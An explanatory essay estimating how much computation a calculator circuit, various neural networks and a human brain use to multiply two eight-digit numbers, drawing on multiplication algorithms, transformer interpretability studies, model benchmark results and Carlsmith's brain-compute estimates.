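# Multiplication on a calculator, a neural network and a human brain: what the difference in computing cost says about future AI efficiency

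## The comparison, its units, and what multiplication costs a calculator

A calculator, a neural network and a human brain can all multiply two large numbers, but the amount of computation they use differs by many factors of ten. A processor with a multiplier circuit needs a single instruction. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, performs trillions of elementary operations to write out the same digits, and a person working with pencil and paper uses even more, if common estimates of the brain's computing power are right. In a 2022 exchange on an internet forum, people discussed whether this gap means that better software might one day let general-purpose AI do its other work with a small fraction of the computation it uses now. The usual reply is that multiplication is an unrepresentative task, and that little follows from it about writing, planning or research.

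According to *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?* (Boykis, 2024), a calculator turns key presses into binary numbers, holds them in registers (small, fast storage cells) and applies a built-in routine when the user presses an operation key. A language model instead splits the question into pieces of text, converts each piece into a list of numbers and passes the lists through the whole network. The network then outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

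### Units and terms

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, which computers store in a form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits and a movable point. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures its rate. For example, a chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for ten seconds performs 10^16 FLOP. Many publications write "FLOPS" for either, which causes confusion.

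An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a machine that needs a trillion operations for a task uses twelve orders of magnitude more than a machine that needs one. The arithmetic gap is the number of operations a neural network or brain uses for a multiplication, divided by the number a calculator uses for it.

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it. The input, such as text or an image, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Its output is the input to the next layer. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over a huge number of examples to improve the answers. Running a network consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so the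 FLOP is a natural unit for measuring it. A language model asked to multiply two numbers performs a vast number of multiplications to produce the answer.

Training compute is the computation used to make a system able to do a task, and running compute is the computation the system then uses to do it. The arithmetic gap is a difference in running compute. A calculator is not literally trained, although engineers had to design its circuits.

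A special-purpose program is a program or circuit for one kind of task. A multiplier circuit is an extreme example. A general-purpose system, such as a brain or a large language model, handles many kinds of task with the same machinery. Computer processors are sometimes called general-purpose too, because they can run any program, but a processor running a calculator program does only what that program specifies.

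### One product, worked by hand and by machine

The example throughout is

12,345,678 × 87,654,321 = 1,082,152,022,374,638.

The school method multiplies one factor by each digit of the other, shifts each result to its proper place and adds the results.

| Digit of 87,654,321 | 12,345,678 × digit | In its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,345,678 | 12,345,678 |
| 2 | 24,691,356 | 246,913,560 |
| 3 | 37,037,034 | 3,703,703,400 |
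| 4 | 49,382,712 | 49,382,712,000 |
| 5 | 61,728,390 | 617,283,900,000 |
| 6 | 74,074,068 | 7,407,406,800,000 |
| 7 | 86,419,746 | 86,419,746,000,000 |
| 8 | 98,765,424 | 987,654,240,000,000 |
| Sum | | 1,082,152,022,374,638 |

Each row takes eight one-digit products, so the table takes 64. Each row also takes up to seven additions for carries. Combining the rows takes another 49 additions, because their 64 digits fall in 15 columns, and most columns pass a carry to the next. The total is a little under two hundred steps, counting each lookup of a digit product and each addition of a digit to a running sum as one step.

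A modern processor replaces all of this with one 64-bit multiply instruction. In binary, the factors have 24 and 27 digits and the product has 50, so each fits in a 64-bit register. Not every calculator has a circuit for this. Boykis notes that basic hardware calculators multiply through a series of additions, which takes many small steps on a very simple chip. The comparison's "one operation" applies to a calculator program on an ordinary computer or phone.

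The instruction performs an integer operation, not a floating-point one, so "one FLOP" is a convention here for "one machine operation". Multiplying the same two factors in floating point would take one FLOP in the literal sense and would also get all sixteen digits right. Double precision, the standard 64-bit floating-point format, keeps 53 significant binary digits, so it can exactly represent every whole number up to 2^53, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. The product is about an eighth of that.

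### Inside the multiplier

The single instruction hides a lot of work. A hardware multiplier carries out the school method in binary, with all the rows at once.

One-digit products are trivial to compute in binary because the product of two digits is 1 only when both are 1. A single AND gate, one of the simplest logic circuits, computes each product. A 64-bit multiplier forms 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these products, arranged in 64 shifted rows called partial products.

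An adder tree then combines the rows. Its building block is the full adder, a circuit that takes three bits from the same column and outputs their sum as two bits, one for that column and one to carry into the next. A layer of full adders therefore turns every three rows into two. Successive layers reduce 64 rows to 43, 29, 20, 14, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and finally 2, so ten layers are enough. A conventional fast adder sums the last two rows.

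The same reasoning gives a rough gate count. Each full adder reduces the number of bits by one, so reducing 4,096 bits to the 128 bits of a full-width product takes about 4,000 full adders. With five gates per adder, plus the AND gates, the total is about 24,000 gates. Real designs recode one factor to halve the number of rows and use extra gates to increase speed, so "some tens of thousands" is a safer estimate. A circuit just wide enough for the example's 24-bit and 27-bit factors would need fewer than 4,000 gates.

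*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) tabulates published energy values for modern chips. A 16-bit floating-point operation uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), and switching a single gate uses 0.1 to 100 femtojoules. The table doesn't include a 64-bit integer multiply, but its energy can be estimated roughly in two ways. The first is to scale up from the 16-bit operation. A 16-bit floating-point multiplier works on 11 significant bits, so it forms 121 one-bit products, while a 64-bit multiply forms 4,096. If energy grows in proportion, the 64-bit multiply uses about 5 picojoules (5 × 10^-12 joules). The second is to count gates. If 24,000 gates each switch once at the low end of the range, they use 2.4 picojoules. The high end would give a thousand times more, so the two estimates agree only if the gates are efficient. A few picojoules is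 a reasonable working figure for the arithmetic alone.

### How the cost grows with the number of digits

The school method needs n² one-digit products to multiply two n-digit numbers, so doubling the length quadruples the work. For most of history nobody knew a better method, and in 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that none existed. Afshani, Freksen and colleagues (2019) recount in *Lower Bounds for Multiplication via Network Coding* that Kolmogorov organized a seminar at Moscow State University to prove the conjecture, and that a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, refuted it within a week.

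Karatsuba's trick is easy to follow on the example. Split each factor in half, into 1234 and 5678, and into 8765 and 4321. The obvious way to multiply the halves takes four smaller products. Karatsuba needs three:

- 1234 × 8765 = 10,816,010, the top part;
- 5678 × 4321 = 24,534,638, the bottom part;
- (1234 + 5678) × (8765 + 4321) = 6912 × 13,086 = 90,450,432.

Subtracting the top and bottom parts from the last product leaves 55,099,784, the same middle part that the two missing products would have given. Putting the three parts in their places (the top followed by eight zeros, the middle by four) and adding them gives 1,082,152,022,374,638 again. Using the same method on the smaller products saves more multiplications. Three rounds bring eight-digit factors down to single digits with about 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 products instead of 64. In general, the number of products for n-digit factors grows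 as n^1.585, where 1.585 is the base-2 logarithm of 3. The method also requires extra additions and bookkeeping, so it saves work only for fairly long numbers.

Faster methods treat each number's digits as the coefficients of a polynomial. Enough values of a polynomial determine its coefficients, and the value of a product at any point is the product of the two values there. So one can evaluate both polynomials at many points, multiply the two values at each point, and recover the product's coefficients from the results. With well-chosen points, the fast Fourier transform does both conversions quickly. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used this idea in 1971 to multiply in on the order of n log n log log n operations, and conjectured that the minimum is on the order of n log n. Their method is probably still the most widely used for very large integers, through the free GMP library.

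*Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2021) gives an algorithm that reaches the conjectured figure. In the Schönhage–Strassen method, every round of recursion takes about as much work as the one before it, so the number of rounds, which grows as log log n, adds an extra factor to the total. The 2021 algorithm rearranges the problem into an array with many dimensions. Each round then takes K/d times as much work as the previous one, where K is a fixed constant and d is the number of dimensions. When d is larger than K, the work decreases with each round, and the total stays within a constant multiple of the first round's work. In the main proof K is 1,728 and d is 1,729, so the decrease is very slow. Harvey and van der Hoeven list refinements that bring K down to 8, but they don't try to produce a practical method.

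| Digits in each factor | n² | n^1.585 | n log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 27 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 57,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 3.2 billion | 20 million |

The table leaves out the constant factors, which determine which method is best for short numbers. For multiplying eight-digit numbers on a chip, the school method is still the sensible choice.

### Nobody knows the cheapest way to multiply

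All of these are upper bounds on the number of steps multiplication needs. The known lower bounds are far weaker. For an ordinary computer, which theorists model as a Turing machine with several tapes, the only proven lower bound is proportional to n, because the machine needs time to write down the answer. Mathematicians have proved a lower bound of n log n only for restricted versions of the task, such as "online" multiplication, where the machine must output each digit of the product before it reads the next digits of the factors.

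Other results depend on unproven assumptions. Afshani and colleagues showed that, if a conjecture about networks is true, a circuit needs on the order of n log n gates even to shift a string of bits by a given number of places, which amounts to multiplying by a power of two. The conjecture is that mixing data streams together never lets an undirected network carry more than plain forwarding does. In *Integer multiplication is at least as hard as matrix transposition*, Harvey and van der Hoeven (2025) linked multiplication in a similar way to transposition, which swaps the rows and columns of a table of bits. If transposition takes as long as they expect on a Turing machine, multiplication needs n log n steps. Nobody can prove a useful lower bound for transposition either, even though it only moves data around.

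The conjecture may be false. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and one of them presents a method claimed to multiply in n(log n)^(1−κ) steps for a small positive κ. *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors* (Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı, 2026) builds on the claim and puts κ at about 0.00004. This short preprint is weak support because it takes the OpenAI framework as given and wrongly describes the 2021 theorem as conditional. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* quotes OpenAI's description of the collection as "raw research data, rather than polished academic papers". *Encrypted Fixed-Point Multiplication in Quasilinear Complexity*, from November 2026, still cites n log n as the best bound.

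If the claim holds up, it will matter almost only to theorists. For numbers a billion bits long, a κ of that size would save about one part in seven thousand, even if the new method had no extra overhead. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reproduces a summary that describes the result as perhaps the most shocking of the collection but not practical. By the 2025 theorem, a Turing machine that multiplied faster than n log n would also give a faster way to transpose tables, and a circuit that beat n log n for multiplication would refute the network conjecture.

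Exact minimums are hard to find even for tiny multipliers. *The multiplicative complexity of the three-bit low-half multiplier* (2026) covers multiplication of numbers from 0 to 7, keeping only the lowest three bits of the product. It counts AND-type operations but not additions without carry. The school method uses seven such operations, and the paper gives a proof, checkable by hand, that every circuit needs at least six. No comparable result exists for 64 bits. The calculator therefore represents the best that engineers currently achieve, and the arithmetic gap is measured from that, not from a mathematical minimum.

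### Other measures give other ratios

Counting operations also gives different kinds of operations equal weight. *Brain Efficiency*, a forum post on how close the brain comes to physical limits, lists energy, space, speed, circuit size and the amount of data needed for learning as separate kinds of efficiency. A machine can do well on one and badly on another.

Precision is the first complication. Neural networks mostly compute with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The standard 16-bit floating-point format has a maximum of 65,504, so it cannot hold either factor in the example. A 64-bit multiplication requires about 34 times as many one-bit products as a 16-bit one, by the count above, although both count as a single operation.

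Suppose, as a round number, that a network uses 10^12 16-bit operations to compute the product. The ratio to the calculator's single multiply is then 10^12 by operation count. The ratio by arithmetic energy is smaller, about 3 × 10^10, because 10^12 operations at 150 femtojoules each use 0.15 joules, while the single multiply uses about 5 picojoules. The ratio by time is smaller still, about 10^6, because the network's operations can run in parallel. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would finish in a millisecond at full speed, while a multiply instruction takes roughly a nanosecond.

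Fetching numbers from memory can take far more energy than multiplying them. In the same energy table, reading one bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5 picojoules, as much as an entire 64-bit multiplication. Fetching two 64-bit factors therefore takes 640 picojoules, over a hundred times the energy of multiplying them. Two 16-bit factors take 160 picojoules to fetch and 0.15 to multiply, a ratio of about a thousand. Chips avoid most of this energy use by keeping numbers close to the arithmetic circuits and using each one many times before fetching the next. How well they do this can affect electricity use more than the number of FLOP does.

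## What multiplication costs a neural network

The electricity a neural network uses depends on the chip it runs on, but the number of operations it performs follows almost directly from its size and the amount of text it handles. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words, parts of words or groups of digits. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, networks whose layers each have two parts. The first, attention, lets the current token draw on information from earlier tokens, and the second processes each token separately.

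### Two FLOP per parameter per token

A layer that turns 1,000 incoming numbers into 1,000 outgoing ones has a million weights. For each token, the layer does one multiplication and one addition per weight. That makes two FLOP per weight, or two million for the layer.

The same count applies to every layer, which gives a simple rule:

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights. Active parameters are the ones a network uses for a given token. Many large models contain parallel blocks and use only a few of them at a time. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B refers to its 235 billion total parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Both the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes count.

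The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones. This takes about 4 × n × d FLOP per layer, where n is the number of earlier tokens and d is how many numbers the layer uses to represent each token. A model with 80 layers and d = 10,000 has roughly 10^11 weights, so the rule gives 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. With 1,000 earlier tokens, the comparisons add about 3 × 10^9 FLOP, which is less than 2%. They add a significant share only when the text is very long.

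### Three networks, one product

The cost of 12,345,678 × 87,654,321 depends mainly on which network does the work and how much it writes.

The first case is a transformer with 10^8 parameters that has learned only arithmetic and uses one token per digit. The two factors have 16 digits in total and the product has another 16, so with the multiplication and equals signs the equation takes 34 tokens. Processing them takes 7 × 10^9 FLOP, or about 10^10.

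The second is a general language model that has 10^11 active parameters and writes the answer straight away. If its tokens hold up to three digits, each factor takes three tokens and the product takes six. A reasonable total, including the symbols and the wording of the question, is 25 tokens, which requires 5 × 10^12 FLOP.

In the third case, the same model writes 2,000 tokens of working before it answers, which costs 4 × 10^14 FLOP.

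| Network | Tokens | FLOP | Energy at 10^12 FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 parameters, arithmetic only | 34 | 10^10 | 0.01 joules |
| 10^11 active parameters, direct answer | 25 | 5 × 10^12 | 5 joules |
| 10^11 active parameters, with working | 2,000 | 4 × 10^14 | 400 joules |

The parameter counts are round assumptions, but the token counts are realistic. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports how many tokens language models wrote per multiplication. Qwen3 235B wrote 22 on average when it answered directly and 5,789 when it reasoned first. With 22 billion active parameters, it used about 10^12 and 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP respectively, excluding the computation for processing the question.

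The energy column is based on a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on one kilowatt. At that rate, the third case uses as much energy as a 10-watt light bulb does in 40 seconds. This figure leaves out the energy needed to fetch weights from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit weight takes about 80 picojoules, while the two FLOP that use it take 2 picojoules. A machine that served one person, one token at a time, would therefore use about 40 times as much energy. Companies avoid this by processing many users' requests together.

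### Why the middle digits are hardest

To get the product right, a network has to do some equivalent of the school method. From right to left, the digits of the first factor are a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and those of the second are b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. The total for column k of the answer is the sum of every product aᵢ × bⱼ for which i + j = k, plus the carry from the column to its right. The last digit of that total is the answer's digit in column k, and the rest carries over to the next column.

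In the example, the rightmost column has a single product, 8 × 1 = 8. The next has 8 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 23, which gives a 3 and carries 2. The eighth column from the right has eight products:

8×8 + 7×7 + 6×6 + 5×5 + 4×4 + 3×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 204.

The carry from the seventh column is 18, so the total is 222. The answer digit is 2 and the next carry is 22. This digit depends on all 16 digits of the two factors and, including the effect of carries, on 36 of the 64 one-digit products. The first digits of the answer are easier because a rough estimate usually gives them. For example, 12 million times 88 million is a little over 10^15, so the product begins with 10.

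Language models also write the answer from left to right, but the first digits can depend on carries from later ones. A model that writes only the answer has to account for those carries before it has written the later digits.

### Looking inside a network that multiplies

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined small transformers that multiply two four-digit numbers. Their main network had two layers with four attention heads each. A head is a unit of attention that selects its own set of earlier tokens. They wrote all numbers backwards, units first, and compared three ways of training:

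- With ordinary training, the network saw only questions and answers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products, and a network with 12 layers did no better.
- In the second method, the training examples at first included the full working. The researchers then removed eight tokens of it after each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. This network got all 1,000 test products right.
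- The third method included no working, but it also trained the network to predict the column total at each answer digit. Accuracy reached 99%.

In the network that scored 100%, the first layer gathers pairs of digits. At each position in the text, a head attends to one digit from each factor and stores a blend of the two there. When the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer read the positions that hold the pairs for that column. Bai and colleagues could estimate the column total from the network's internal numbers with a simple linear formula. The same method gave much larger errors on the network with ordinary training.

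In the successful network, the digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism when projected into three dimensions, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The unsuccessful network has no obvious pattern.

With ordinary training, the network consistently learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between. Training makes small changes that immediately reduce the error, and here it settled on a solution that ignored many of the digit pairs needed to compute the middle digits. The third method succeeded with only a better training signal, so the network was large enough for the task. This is strong evidence about four-digit multiplication in very small transformers, but large language models may use other methods.

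Earlier work also suggested that the difficulty lies more in the training than in the size of the network. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), Shen, Bubeck and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on 300,000 examples. By changing how the training data presented the numbers, they got almost perfect direct answers for 12-digit factors and good results for 15-digit ones. Deng, Choi and Shieber introduced the method of gradually removing the working in a 2024 paper, where they applied it to a 12-layer model already trained on English text. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) summarises another 2024 finding, that language models often get the first digit of a product right but the last one wrong, although the last digit depends only on the last digits of the factors.

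### Subtasks and written working

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, started with an easier problem, multiplying a long number by a single digit. They divided it into subtasks: finding one-digit products, using a carry from the previous column, and handling a carry that causes another carry. A one-layer transformer learned these in order of difficulty. In a network with three attention heads, each head specialised. When the researchers replaced one head's output with its average value, errors on one-digit products rose sharply, while disabling either of the other two heads had little effect on them. A different head mattered most for cascading carries.

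The same small network failed completely when both factors had five digits. It always got the last digit right and usually the first, but it got most of the middle digits right only about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Qiu and colleagues then tried three changes, separately and together.

| Change to the network or its data | Five-digit products correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Answer digits in reverse order | 0% |
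| More layers | 79.1% |
| Written working | 80.2% |
| More layers and written working | 99.3% |
| Reverse order and written working | 99.6% |
| Reverse order and more layers | 99.9% |
| All three | 100% |

More layers give the network more successive steps for each token, and written working lets it spread the steps over many tokens. Either makes the task mostly possible. Reversing the digits helps only once the network has one of these, because it can then use the digits it has already written to work out the next carry. The paper also claims that transformers share cognitive processes with human learners, but the results support this only loosely, because any system would probably learn one-digit products before the cascading carries that depend on them.

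Writing out the steps doesn't always help a network multiply. Kasliwal (2026) trained six-layer networks to split a multiplication into simple products and then add them up (*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*). On 983 × 43, one network found all six products correctly (36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9) but added them to get 43,992 instead of 42,269. The best version got 11.2% of 1,000 problems right, although no factor had more than three digits.

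Kasliwal concludes that the network can't add so many numbers in one step and suggests adding them two at a time, but did not test this. The amount of numbers to add may be only part of the explanation, because the networks of Qiu and colleagues also had to add five partial products at once, and with reversed digits they almost always succeeded. Kasliwal's networks wrote the total from left to right and used tokens that split numbers unevenly. The test also picked each token at random according to the network's probabilities, which adds errors that always taking the most likely token would avoid. All the results come from a single training run per design.

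Larger models seem biased toward splitting numbers by place value. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measured how readily two Qwen models would continue a solution that began with one of three methods. They continued more readily from splitting one factor into parts, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36, than from column multiplication or from rounding followed by a correction. This shows which opening words fit the model best, but its internal calculation could be different. Further training on examples of one particular method changed 230 answers from right to wrong and only five from wrong to right.

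### How well current models multiply without tools

Many chatbots can now use a calculator program, so a test of the network itself must exclude that. Older models did poorly on longer numbers. When Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 100 products at each factor length, its accuracy fell from 99% for one-digit factors to 43% for three digits and 5% for five.

Kreitner and colleagues ran the most informative test of newer models. They gave eight leading models from 2025 the same 500 multiplications, with factors of up to 15 significant digits, and told them not to use tools. They tested five of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

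| Model | Correct with little or no reasoning | Tokens | Correct with full reasoning | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 22 | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 12 | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 101 | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 22 | 27.8% | 13,698 |

GPT OSS 120B, tested only with full reasoning, got 87.2% right with 1,820 tokens. A model that writes more than another is therefore not necessarily more accurate. The researchers could not rule out that the closed models, GPT-5 and Gemini, used hidden tools, so they treat those scores as upper limits.

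The direct answer at 5 × 10^12 FLOP will usually be wrong, since direct answers failed about four times in five on the test even though it included many short factors. A general model needs written working to get the example right with any reliability, and 2,000 tokens is a low estimate of the length of that working. If the working were as long as GPT-5's average, a model with 10^11 active parameters would use 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP.

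Balter and colleagues tested some later models on 10,000 products, presented as text, images and, in some cases, speech. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in both factors by the number of nonzero digits. Two four-digit numbers without zeros score 64, two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100, and the example scores 256. With typed numbers, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 fell to 50% accuracy at a score of about 70. The curve fitted to GPT-5.4's results gives 68% accuracy at a score of 64 and less than 1% at 100. The models read the numbers almost perfectly in every format, so the errors came from the calculation.

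Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the other models. It made no mistakes up to a score of 100 and began to fail only at about 360, which corresponds to a pair of ten-digit numbers. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens, which probably explains much of its lead.

The newest results come from *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal web test by a developer known as sanand0, who gave each model seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Seven problems are a very small sample, and repeating them adds little. The hardest one uses the digits in order, so its answer may well appear in the training data. Also, sanand0 doesn't report whether the models could use tools.

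The May 2025 test had the wrong expected answer for its hardest problem. The correct product is about 1.2 × 10^17, too large for JavaScript's double-precision numbers to store exactly, and the program had rounded it. The update reports that no model solved this problem in May 2025 and describes the new perfect scores as a major improvement, but the earlier test would have marked a correct answer wrong.

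Language models also make errors in long additions, which multiplication by hand depends on. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models on sums of random numbers with up to 100 digits, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The one exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

### A small network can match a large one

Kreitner and colleagues also trained their own networks, with 117 million parameters. In the most successful version, each number is a single token that encodes its 64-bit double-precision form. The network reads both factors in full and produces all the bits of the product at once. It got 97.8% of multiplications exactly right, the same score as GPT-5 with full reasoning. GPT-5's 500 problems were a subset of the small networks' test, so the two scores are comparable.

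The small network used about eight tokens per problem, or 2 × 10^9 FLOP. If GPT-5 has around 10^11 active parameters (OpenAI has not published the figure), it used nearly a million times as many FLOP. Much of the small network's success comes from the binary format, in which each one-digit product is a simple AND, as in a hardware multiplier. A network of the same size with one token per decimal digit used about 50 tokens and got 78.4% right.

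### What it costs to learn multiplication

Training a network takes about three times as much computation per token as running it. The network first processes the example as usual, which takes two FLOP per parameter. The error is then passed back through the layers. For each weight, this takes one multiplication and one addition to pass the error to the previous layer, and another of each to calculate how the weight should change. These four additional FLOP bring the total to six per parameter per token.

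With this rule, the published details give rough training costs:

| Network | What it learned | Training data | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, one layer with written working | Five-digit products | 320,000 examples | 6 × 10^14 |
| Bai and colleagues, two layers | Four-digit products | 80,800 examples, 13 passes | about 3 × 10^15 |
| Kreitner and colleagues, 117 million parameters | Products of up to 15 significant digits, other number tasks and text | up to 10 billion tokens | 7 × 10^18 |
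| General model, 10^11 active parameters | Everything it can do | 10^13 tokens | 6 × 10^24 |

The first row is based on 3.1 million weights, calculated from the layer sizes, and an assumed length of about 100 tokens per example. The second is based on assumed values of ten million weights and 50 tokens. The last row is only illustrative, and nobody can say how much of such a model's training goes into arithmetic.

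Training even the least demanding of these networks takes more computation than a single multiplication does in any of the three cases. Training adds little computation per multiplication if the network does enough of them. The network that reads numbers in binary would have to do nearly four billion multiplications before running it had taken as much computation as training it.

The order of the examples can also determine whether training works. Kreitner and colleagues started with easy multiplications and moved on to harder ones as the network improved. Without this ordering, the same binary network correctly produced about 39% of the leading digits before its first error, compared with 99% with it.

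### A network with weights set by hand

Someone who knows how to multiply can skip training and set the weights by hand. The multiplier circuit described earlier is a good starting point, because an ordinary network can reproduce its parts exactly.

The AND of two bits x and y is max(0, x + y − 1), which is a weighted sum followed by the rule that replaces negative values with zero. For a full adder, let t be the number of ones among its three input bits. The carry is

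max(0, t − 1) − max(0, t − 2),

which is 0 when t is 0 or 1, and 1 when t is 2 or 3. The bit that stays in the column is t minus twice the carry.

The example's factors have 24 and 27 bits, so the network needs 648 ANDs and about 600 full adders. Each AND takes roughly 4 FLOP and each adder roughly 30, so the whole multiplication takes about 20,000 FLOP. Standard network software would also multiply by all the zero weights between unconnected units, which would raise the total to a few million FLOP. A network whose units square their inputs would need only a handful of operations, because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, but squaring is itself a multiplication.

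A hand-set network of this kind needs no examples and makes no mistakes, but it can only multiply. Neural networks can therefore need anywhere from about 2 × 10^4 FLOP to 4 × 10^14 FLOP or more to compute this single product, a range of ten orders of magnitude. Among networks that learned from examples, the range is about five orders of magnitude. The arithmetic gap between calculators and neural networks depends on the network and how much working it writes, so any figure for the gap should specify both. The figure of trillions of operations applies to large general-purpose models.

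## What multiplication costs a human brain

Researchers can calculate the number of operations in a network from its size and the length of the text. They have no such count for a brain, which doesn't compute in FLOP, and they can record only a limited number of its neurons at once. A FLOP/s figure for a brain is therefore an estimate of how powerful a computer would need to be to do the same work.

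The estimate used here comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation.

### From synapses to FLOP/s

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At each synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the receiving neuron sends out its own spike.

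Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model this signalling well enough to reproduce what the brain can do. It multiplies three quantities:

- **Synapses.** The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total.
- **Spikes per second.** Recordings in living brains mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second for each neuron, but they probably favour the most active cells. Spikes also use energy. A 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie found that an average of 1.8 per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and put the average in the cortex at 0.16. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1.
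- **FLOP per spike through a synapse.** In the simplest model, a spike adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which is one addition. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. More detailed models need more operations. One by Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for the way the effect of a spike changes over 20 milliseconds.

| Quantity | Low | High |
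|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The 100 in the table is the top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP/s, divided by 10^15 spikes per second. It has to cover learning and the process that determines whether each neuron fires, as well as the synapses. The brain also uses other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, but Carlsmith doubts that modelling them would add much to the total.

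The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the model needs. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a simplified network to 10^43 FLOP/s for a simulation of how single molecules behave.

Carlsmith's functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. An efficient image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so the task takes 10^10 FLOP/s. If this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, and fully matching human performance would take 100 times as much computation (Carlsmith calls both figures "very made-up"), the visual cortex would need 10^14 FLOP/s. It contains roughly 1–10% of the brain's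 neurons, so the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

The limit method uses the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit. An ideal computer running on the brain's roughly 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The communication method compares how fast signals move around brains and computers. The group AI Impacts used it to estimate 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a result that Carlsmith did not check.

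Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is necessary. Neither probability rests on firm science. When he wrote, nobody had built a simulation of the worm *C. elegans* that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations, even though it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. He also describes how two researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor, and found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processes information.

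### Enough computation, not observed computation

Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer could study the steel bridge and conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough, even though the steel bridge contains no bricks and a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough computation to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, but it is neither a count of the brain's operations nor the minimum needed.

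People often quote estimates of the brain's computing speed as if they were measurements. In a forum post on the efficiency of brains, for example, Jesse cites Carlsmith for the claim that the brain "delivers" roughly 11 petaFLOP/s, then divides the body's energy use by that figure to get the energy used per FLOP.

Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is for a machine that could do any cognitive task a person can. Multiplying this rate by the time a person takes to multiply two eight-digit numbers therefore gives the computation needed to run such a machine for that long. A computer that only has to multiply the two numbers can do it with a single machine instruction.

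### Pencil and paper

Five minutes is a reasonable estimate of how long an ordinary adult would take to work out 12,345,678 × 87,654,321 by hand. The school method takes a little under two hundred steps, so five minutes allows about a second and a half for each, including the time to write 64 digits of working and 16 digits of answer.

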